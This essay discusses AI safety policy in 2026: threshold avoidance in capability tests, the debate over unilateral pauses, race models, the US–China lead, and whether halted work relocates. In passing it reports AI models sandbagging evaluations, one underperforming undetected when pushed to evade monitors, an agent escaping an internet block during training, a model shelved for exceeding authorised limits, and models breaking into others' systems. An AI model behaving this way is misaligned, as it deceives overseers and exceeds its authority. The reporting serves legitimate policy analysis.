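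A reasonable person could reach that conclusion from this evidence, but so could someone engaged in motivated reasoning. CBRN-4 required "substantial" help to a state programme, and it is unclear whether a doubling counts as substantial. thezvi accepted the result but was suspicious that scores on dangerous tasks had barely moved while scores on related harmless ones had risen. He also thought it unacceptable that Anthropic still called its analysis of the danger at this level preliminary. Williams and Freund note that the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 protections either. A vague threshold leaves honest staff unsure whether a model has crossed it, and makes it easier for anyone who doesn't want to declare a crossing to avoid doing so.

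### Were the tests half-hearted?

There is less evidence that companies weaken the tests themselves. A developer that wanted a low score would not build a scaffold that more than doubles its model's performance and then publish the result. It also would not pay for a randomised trial on biological weapons like the one Anthropic funded after activating ASL-3. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

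Outside testing was more limited. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did not reach a formal assessment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested, and there was too little time to work around this. Short deadlines make testers less likely to find a dangerous ability, which helps a company that would rather not find one. But companies racing to release models also set short deadlines when no stop condition applies.

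A model can also sandbag, meaning that it performs below its ability on a test. Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of sandbagging. A researcher reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit cases, though the company admitted that the check could easily have missed subtler ones. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. A false negative therefore does not prove that a developer was avoiding the truth, because the developer could have reported the low score in good faith.

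### Woodpeckers in North Carolina

Economists have measured efforts by forest owners to avoid triggering a costly restriction. The US Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging the habitat of a protected species, even on their own land. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so a landowner whose trees attract the bird can lose the right to cut them. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) examines whether landowners in North Carolina were cutting their trees early to avoid losing that right.

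The study used data on more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut it, and the younger the trees were when they were felled. Distance to the woodpeckers should have made little difference if landowners cared only about timber prices and tree growth. Landowners destroyed some of the habitat the rule was supposed to protect because they feared the rule would restrict them.

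The study supports the idea that people act to avoid a trigger when they stand to lose a lot from it. It is weaker evidence about tests, because the landowners profited from their land before the rule could apply, rather than hiding woodpeckers or refusing to look for them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that hurries to release a model, or to use it for research, before the next round of testing. Woodpeckers also posed little danger to landowners, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm the people who run AI companies.

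Lueck and Michael could detect avoidance because felled trees are visible and the threat of regulation varied from plot to plot. Researchers studying AI have only a handful of frontier developers to compare, and most evidence of the relevant decisions is inside the companies.

### Telling avoidance from honest uncertainty

An honest company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold will sometimes declare it too early and sometimes too late, and the consequences of declaring won't affect which mistake it makes. A company that is avoiding a finding will demand stronger evidence when those consequences are worse for it. One can therefore look for avoidance by comparing how a company treats doubt at thresholds with mild consequences and at thresholds with severe ones.

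Anthropic's record is mixed. In May 2025, doubt about the risk was enough for Anthropic to activate ASL-3. In February 2026, it was unsure whether the AI R&D-4 threshold had been reached and did not declare it. This looks like a change of standard, but declaring AI R&D-4 would have been a fairly small burden, so avoiding that burden is not a convincing reason for the change. It would be a convincing reason not to declare CBRN-4, where the burden was larger, but there Anthropic at least had experts' judgements to support a negative finding.

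Companies could make such comparisons easier by deciding in advance which results count and what will replace a test that has become too easy for a model. thezvi complains that Anthropic can decide a model hasn't crossed a threshold even after the model passes a test meant to show that it has. A company that had named the replacement evidence before seeing the scores could show that it hadn't switched tests to avoid an unwelcome result.

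Staff surveys could also produce checkable answers. METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a field for any percentage. A company could follow up with a random sample of respondents instead of only those who gave worrying answers. If employees gave each of ten models a 10% chance of crossing a threshold, one crossing would be about what they predicted, while five would suggest that their estimates were consistently too low. Someone outside the company would have to decide which models had crossed the threshold.

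The end of Anthropic's pause commitment in February 2026 offers a natural experiment, because finding that a model had the triggering capability suddenly had less serious consequences for the company. A study could give outside testers models from before and after the change, with full access and enough time, and have them apply one fixed standard to all of them. If Anthropic had been avoiding positive findings because of their consequences, the testers should disagree with its negative results more often for the models it judged while the commitment was in force. Counting declarations before and after the change would not settle much, since the models improved and Anthropic reworded some thresholds at the same time.

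## Does a developer or country that stops lose the lead?

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander and Geoffrey Irving, who both take the dangers of AI seriously, disagreed in public about whether a careful company should stop alone. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against it in his essay "Against SURA". Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander had picked the weakest version of the idea. Their exchange distinguishes a company that leaves the race from one that pauses to see who follows.

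### Alexander's case for staying in the race

SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, quotes Alexander's definition in full. Under this definition, SURA requires companies that take the danger seriously to stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. It also requires their worried employees to quit, including those who work on safety, and a worried country to ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do. According to Alexander, people who hold this view have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway."

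Alexander compares SURA with two other strategies. He supports Plan A, a global pause. In his earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause repeatedly explains that China and the United States would both slow the training of new models, but an opponent keeps misunderstanding this as a proposal for America to stop alone. Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in Plan C, his name for everything else. In the version of Plan C he wants to protect, careful companies build very powerful AI well before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. They release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies catch up (the essay, as quoted in Vitalik 2026, *Contra Scott on SURA*).

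If the careful companies stop, they have no lead left to use. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff Alexander is weighing. Let a be the chance of a global pause, and c the chance that Plan C works if no pause comes. If a global pause always ends well, the overall chance of a good outcome is a + (1 − a) × c. With a at 10% and c at 60%, that is 64%. Suppose that stopping unilaterally raises a to 15%, because it alarms governments, but lowers c to 50%. The overall chance falls to 57.5%, so stopping does harm in this example.

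The same stop helps if Plan C is assumed less likely to work. If c starts at 10% and falls to 8%, the overall chance rises from 19% to about 22%. The case against stopping alone therefore depends heavily on how well the careful companies would use their lead. Alexander told Oliver Habryka of LessWrong that a really good version of Plan C had at least a 90% chance of working. Habryka thought it "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months.

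Alexander also believes that SURA makes a global pause less likely. thezvi disagrees because he expects public resignations to help the campaign for one. He accepts that Plan C would suffer if every careful person left the frontier, but doubts that anyone can tell whether one more departure helps or hurts. Vitalik, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts in practice to the openly nationalist argument that we must build powerful AI first because it is dangerous and we are the good guys. If several companies reason this way, each will regard its own lead as the one worth protecting.

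### Irving's pause with a way back

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander admits, deep into his essay, to attacking a strawman. Irving proposes that a frontier company start by announcing that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research. The company would define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and offer to adapt the definition as other companies and countries join. It would move staff to products and to alignment (the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) instead of dismissing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

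This plan falls outside Alexander's definition because it covers what happens if the race goes on. The company also loses much less than it would by leaving the race. Staff who still have jobs are less likely to take their skills to a competitor, and the product teams can keep improving what customers pay for. The company mainly loses the time it spends waiting and restarting.

A company could instead promise to pause once others do. Irving argues that such a promise is not strictly easier to obtain than an unconditional pause, even though the company gives up nothing at first. To keep the promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would react, which companies rarely do, whereas a company that simply stops needs no such evidence.

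Irving's company does need it later, though, when deciding whether anyone has followed. By then the company has a commercial reason to conclude that nobody has, so it may resume too soon. Its rivals also know that they only have to wait, because a competitor that doesn't join the pause gains as much time as the pause lasts, and the pause then ends by itself. The plan can work only if at least one important rival already wants to stop and is held back mainly by fear of stopping alone.

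### What the rivals want

Karnofsky rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thought some companies would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so this behaviour alone can't show that the comparison is wrong. These companies differ from such a player only if they would also turn down an enforceable agreement under which everyone stopped.

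At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask why two firms that both want to stop might fail to.

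### A model of when to stop

Fudenberg and Koh model two identical firms. Each improves its technology at a fixed speed until it stops, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Progress carries a risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. This risk depends only on the leading firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. Once both firms stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. Both know how large the risk is, and each sees immediately when the other stops.

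A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which progress raises its future profits with the rate at which disaster might destroy them. Suppose two firms are level and share the market equally, and a month of progress by one firm alone would raise its share from 50% to 51%, increasing its profits by 2%. If the chance of disaster during the month is 1%, the firm does better by continuing, even if its rival has stopped. If the chance is 3%, it does better by stopping, provided its rival stops too. In symbols, a firm continues while ∂log π/∂t > λ(t), where π is its profit, t is its level of technology and λ is the rate of disaster.

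Below this threshold, each firm races no matter what the other does. Above it, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, because a rival that continues would still expose it to the disaster and would also take its customers. The firms then have a coordination problem, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither gains by breaking a joint halt.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past the threshold. Suppose both have reached it and one stops. Even with its rival standing still, the other firm stops too, because the added risk of further progress would outweigh the added profit. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows it can stop without being left behind. The argument also works for more than two firms.

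However, the firms always get at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never left the starting point. Such a firm already has most of the market, so it gains little from another step, while a firm with a close competitor gains more. Competition therefore pushes the technology further than a lone firm would take it, but only up to a limit.

This result changes when each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay. If the delay is long, one firm may stop without its rival following in time, and in some outcomes both race until disaster is certain. If the delay is fairly short, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. They therefore overshoot the threshold by an amount that shrinks roughly in line with the average delay, at least under a technical condition on profits.

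Whether firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms always race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that can quickly detect its rival stopping is more tempted to wait for that to happen.

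Karnofsky's opportunistic company would behave much like the crazy type, but it could be rational and simply think the danger is small. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms agree on the risk, but real companies disagree, and inside Karnofsky's grey zone none of them can prove the others wrong. If the leader puts the monthly risk at 3% and its rival puts it at 1%, the leader will stop and the rival will pass it. The proof also assumes that stops are permanent. Irving's company might start again, so a rival that stopped in response could fall behind.

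### A model of how fast to go

Most real restraint means going slower, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis can't do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers three laboratories that choose their speed. Each starts with an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering and finishes with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory sets its speed by choosing a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

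The laboratories' computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles the speed. A laboratory that puts half of its computing power into research takes 18 months to finish. If x is the share it chooses and T is the number of months it takes, Gan's equations reduce to:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays a laboratory by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1. The laboratory makes up some of the lost time because it does more of its work later, when it has more chips. For the same reason, a pause delays a laboratory by less than the length of the pause. By the same equations, a laboratory that did no capability research for the first six months and then went at full speed would finish about 2.4 months late. If it instead paused for six months after the first year, it would finish about 4.4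 months late.

Both results assume the laboratory's supply of chips keeps growing on schedule. A company that lost customers or investors during its pause might not be able to pay for those chips.

In Gan's model, danger comes from using powerful models and from training stronger ones. Both dangers shrink as safety knowledge builds up, and a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slowly gives this knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous stage, but also lengthens each stage. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three laboratories. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, which those that finish earlier are more likely to win.

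Each laboratory hurries because it gets its money sooner, improves its odds of finishing first, and ignores the part of the added danger that falls on its competitors. At full speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without the contest for first place, a laboratory would accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, so it would slow down. Gan therefore attributes nearly all of the pressure to hurry at that speed to the contest.

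When all three race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. This rule is close to a halt, since putting 69 months into the equation gives a research share of about 0.06%.

If one laboratory adopts that share alone, the other two slow down only part of the way, and the industry achieves only part of the reduction in risk. The restrained laboratory still needs 69 months, so its competitors finish first. It is a little surprising that they slow down at all, since Karnofsky thinks a pause would spur competitors on, but Gan warns that their response depends on how the prize is divided and won't always help. The laboratories in this model also choose one speed for the whole period, so none can offer to stay slow only as long as the others do, as Irving wants a company to offer.

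Gan also considers a case in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and all three slow to the pace of the common rule. Real laboratories keep secrets and publish late, but this ideal case shows how much of the racing in the model comes from the chance of a lead. By contrast, the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in the model, because it provides for safety audits without limiting speed.

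The numbers deserve much less confidence than the reasoning. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose the assumed research share of 50%, so the model can't provide independent evidence that fear of losing the lead drives real companies. No strength of contest produces that share if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8% or the period is shorter than about 13 months.

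### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Companies did hold back some of their work in 2026, but never all of it.

| When | Developer | What it held back | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models | Two weeks for most of this work, and until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks for the training environments |
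| Late September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident that it had added enough safeguards |
| October | OpenAI | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | One model |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, with smaller research continuing |

OpenAI gave its August dates in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its restrictions on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in a training run got past a block on internet access on the 20th and contacted an outside chatbot. About a week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

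80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls OpenAI's halt of its biggest training run expensive and admirable. It also notes that a 2025 revision to OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar ones.

OpenAI's competitors kept launching models. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident at OpenAI, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But both companies must have done most of the work on these models before OpenAI paused, so the launches don't show that either sped up to take advantage. Anthropic had recently been restricting some of its own training after its models broke into other organisations' systems.

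OpenAI did not drop out of the race either. In *AI #197*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in early December, about ten weeks after the September incident. He found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. His choice doesn't show that OpenAI's pauses drove customers away, because he attributes it to the model's faults, and OpenAI might have released a model with the same faults if it had never paused.

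Anthropic's year-end delay is the closest so far to Irving's proposal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company put off pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also trained sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

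However, unlike Irving's company, Anthropic did not make the length of its delay depend on what its competitors did. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, but UA.News does not report that they postponed any training. Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement and raised $81.3 billion. Most companies considering a pause could not count on such funding.

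Gan's equations imply that a six-week pause at the start of the period he covers would delay a laboratory by only about half a month. Release dates normally vary too much for such a short delay to be noticeable, and Anthropic's continuing small-scale research should shorten it further. The companies also chose when to pause and what to exempt, and presumably avoided pauses that would have made them lose their position. The 2026 pauses show only that a leading developer can hold back part of its work for weeks and remain a leading developer.

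Amodei says in his second essay on pacing, which thezvi quotes, that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, the company has lost leads and recovered them, which would suggest that leads are easier to regain than Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause commitment implies. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its business, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. Amodei's claim would be more useful with figures for how much revenue or how many months of lead Anthropic gave up each time.

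### If the United States slowed down

A country that stops all of its companies has no domestic rival to worry about, and its lead is usually larger than any one company's. The United States' only close competitor is China. In its June report on AI that builds AI, Anthropic warned that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead." Hahn, of the National University of Singapore, objects in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that Anthropic never specified what would have to happen before a pause could end. Without some idea of how long it would have to stop, a country can't tell whether its lead is long enough.

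ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, has published the most detailed attempt to estimate how a slowdown would affect the American lead. The analysis covers how far behind China is now and how far behind it would be if it couldn't follow American work.

The research institute Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Other evidence from this autumn fits that figure. In a discussion started by Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, another commenter pointed out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index of capabilities. The first American model to exceed that score came out six months earlier, on 23 April. These comparisons use public release dates. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs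 quickly, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to these estimates of the lead.

For the second question, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese competitors, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The remaining gap of six and a half months is close to the one Epoch measured.

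ChinaTalk therefore estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had nobody to follow. The author suspects that the second figure should be somewhat higher, because distillation is only one part of what the author calls "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding close behind someone else. Chinese companies can also buy training data at a lower price a few months after American companies do, read about methods that already work, or steal secrets.

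ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government restricts what companies can use for development, for instance by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. The United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of months to the lead, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each adding about three and a quarter months. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose roughly that much of their lead, and China would have less new American work to learn from.

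The other kind of slowdown, which ChinaTalk doesn't count as pacing, lets companies keep building but makes them hold new models longer for testing. If drafting is worth about six months to China and American companies hold each model for six extra months, Chinese companies must wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen. Such a rule would do little about dangers that arise before release, because the most capable models would still exist inside the laboratories.

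The analysis has several weak points, some of which ChinaTalk raises itself. Its estimate for distillation is based on scarce evidence, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and other estimates vary widely. American companies are also trying to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind even without a slowdown, and withholding models will deprive it of less.

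The United States' average lead of seven months may also be a good deal shorter in the most dangerous abilities, where it would most want to keep a lead. One of these is agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, because coding ability helps a model speed up AI research and attack other people's systems. China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, and seems to have gained the most there from learning from American models. A company can hide its model's reasoning from customers, but the code the model writes and the actions it takes on their computers usually remain visible, so Chinese companies can still learn from them.

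ChinaTalk's conclusion is about a slowdown, and it is considerably weaker if the United States stops altogether. Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already released until they caught up. At the current gap, this might take about seven months, or nine counting unreleased models. They would then take the lead, though they would probably advance much more slowly than the Americans had, because they would have no newer American models to learn from and about a sixteenth of the computing power.

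American officials have shown little interest in finding out how much of their lead they could safely give up. Axios found fear of China among policymakers in July, and the Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

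Abu Baker, by contrast, argues that the gap is large enough to allow a slowdown of about a month without risking the lead, so the first steps need only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to coordinate. Judging by the published estimates, he is probably right about a month, but the officials' fear is better founded for a halt of a year or more.

They also have a reason to care about the size of the lead, not only who holds it. In early December, after an advance in cryptography led American agencies and technology companies to urge a rapid move to new encryption, thezvi warned that future capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead. A lead of several months gives defenders time to repair their systems before others have the same ability. If the United States uses those months for an early slowdown, it won't have them for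 a later one, when the models may be more dangerous and the evidence more persuasive.

Every estimate of the American lead is far shorter than the longest pauses that researchers now propose. In October, more than two dozen researchers from universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada suggested stopping the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Their plan, which Nautilus describes, relies on restricting chip production rather than on staying ahead of China. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run existing ones. The researchers think this could work because a few companies control much of the supply chain for advanced chips.

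## Does the work move to less careful developers or jurisdictions?

Critics who say halted work will go elsewhere may mean the staff, money, training runs, finished models or customers, and a stop affects each differently. Chips are a sensible target for a long halt because they are harder to move than almost anything else a developer needs.

### What could move

Staff at a halted company can leave quickly. California doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco could be working for a local rival within weeks. Moving abroad takes longer and may require a visa. Irving suggests that a company can keep its staff by giving them other work during a pause. For an international halt, Barnett and colleagues list the option of tracking key researchers' locations and employers, in case they join a secret project. They see no technological obstacle,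 though many people would object on other grounds.

Investors can move their money even faster, but few organisations could use it to train a frontier model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of such models, put the cost of training the most capable ones at more than $100 million and projected that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. A halted company also can't easily recover money it has already spent on buildings and chips.

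A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. If each chip does 400 trillion operations a second, that would take 19,000 chips 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site needs about 27 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the electricity company. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. A halted American company would therefore find it easier to move a run to a friendly country that already has the chips, where it could rent a data centre and send the code without shipping any hardware. A rule would prevent this if it applied wherever the company trains, but not if it covered only domestic data centres.

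Model weights are the easiest thing to move because they are files. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove any restraints the developer trained into the model. Barnett and colleagues see no technical difficulty in banning such releases, but they think protecting unpublished weights from theft still requires significant work. Models that run only on approved hardware would limit the damage from a leak, but no working prototype exists yet.

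Customers can switch fairly easily to another model if it does the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this became realistic only last summer, and that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the Chinese open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on this market, and their claim covers many of these tasks, not all. Still, a company that halted its products today would probably lose some customers to open models.

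Most of what moves easily is useful only to a developer that already has chips, so a stop is more likely to strengthen existing rivals than to create new ones.

### How soon open models could reach a halted capability

Open-weight models are the most worrying destination for halted work because nobody can recall them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. The gap is about eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the comparison gave three months and seven points, so open models don't seem to be catching up.

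The scores behind the average are very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the model could be well behind Gemini 3 Pro or well ahead of it.

The lag is longer for some abilities that stop conditions cover. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute put the general lag at four to eight months.

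The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But some of the difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers may use copies of the Chinese models hosted by outside companies, and those copies sometimes perform worse than the originals.

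OpenAI began releasing Astra, its first model with Critical hacking ability, on 3 September 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar ability should appear around March or April 2027.

That model isn't displaced work, because its developers would have built it anyway. If OpenAI had halted Astra before release, the open version would probably have arrived at about the same time, or somewhat later because other companies couldn't have trained their models on Astra's outputs. A halt displaces work only if it speeds up the followers, for example by sending them customers and staff. But if OpenAI alone had halted, the selected defenders who use Astra would have lost their head start of six or seven months.

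Some of the developers following the leaders have also made safety commitments. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu. But a developer's caution matters less once it has published a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can decide how to use them, however careless that person is.

Followers also need far less computing power, which makes them harder to stop with a compute cap. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower. By the same arithmetic as before, its developer, Moonshot, needed only about 1,700 chips for 100 days. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would have blocked GPT-5 and allowed Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot might not have been able to build the model if everyone at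 the frontier had stopped, since followers save computing power partly by learning from the leaders.

### What companies did when AI laws arrived

Opponents of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, made the most explicit predictions that AI companies would leave. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to write and follow a safety plan and to keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Meta warned that developers would be reluctant to publish open models if they might be liable for what other people did with them.

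Wiener replied that leaving would be pointless because the bill covered any company that did business in California, wherever its offices were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither side's claim was tested.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the milder law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. After it took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept their headquarters in San Francisco and released several flagship models during the year. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence of its effects yet.

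The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code of practice on how to comply, while Meta refused. Meta had already withheld some of its Llama models that process images from users in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, though the dispute was mainly over the use of Europeans' personal data for training. Opponents of SB 1047 had predicted that companies would withhold models, and Meta did. But it went on developing them in the same places as before, so withholding them did not reduce the risk from building them or move it elsewhere.

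None of these laws is a good test of a hard stop, because complying with them is easy. In the critics' illustration a stop costs $2 billion, whereas a company complying with SB 53 spends some staff time and suffers the embarrassment of publishing an unflattering document. A company would be foolish to leave its engineers and customers behind to avoid that. The laws are evidence against the broader claim that any frontier regulation drives developers away, and they suggest that Wiener was right to base a rule on where a company sells rather than where it is based. A company can escape such a rule only by giving up its customers in that market, so it will leave only if complying would hurt it more than losing them, as a stop lasting years might.

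### Stem cells after 2001

Evidence about more expensive rules has to come from other sciences. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body and which scientists obtain by destroying embryos. Researchers could use federal money to study cell lines that already existed, but not to create new lines or study any created later. The policy did not limit private, state or local money, so it was much weaker than a ban. But scientists did not expect it, which makes its effects easier to measure.

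In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern counted how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important papers from the field's first years. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became a hot field at the same time but faced no such limits. If foreign citations of the stem-cell papers tripled while American ones only doubled, and both tripled in the comparison field, American stem-cell research would be a third below its expected level.

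The actual shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003. It then shrank to an average of 29% between 2004 and 2007, and by 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish American from foreign output. Scientists at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, but those elsewhere did not. Harvard, for example, had raised about $50 million from donors for its stem-cell institute by 2006 and kept this work physically separate from anything federally funded. American papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but showed no effect after that, while papers by Americans alone fell further.

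A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), examined 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and found no significant effect on the American total. It also sorted other countries by whether their policies allowed the research.

| Share of the world's papers, to 2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
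|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal funding limits) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with constraints, often bans | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of the papers that Vakili and colleagues counted appeared in the first five years after the discovery, so a deep slump in 2002 and 2003 barely affects a total that runs to 2010. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) likewise describes the American contribution over the decade as high and unchanged.

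Work did move, but much of it stayed within the United States. Publications rose sharply in the states that funded the research early and fell in those that never did, and California alone came to produce 30% of the American papers. State money can't explain the start of the recovery, because Furman and colleagues found that little had arrived by then. American scientists also worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained countries, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

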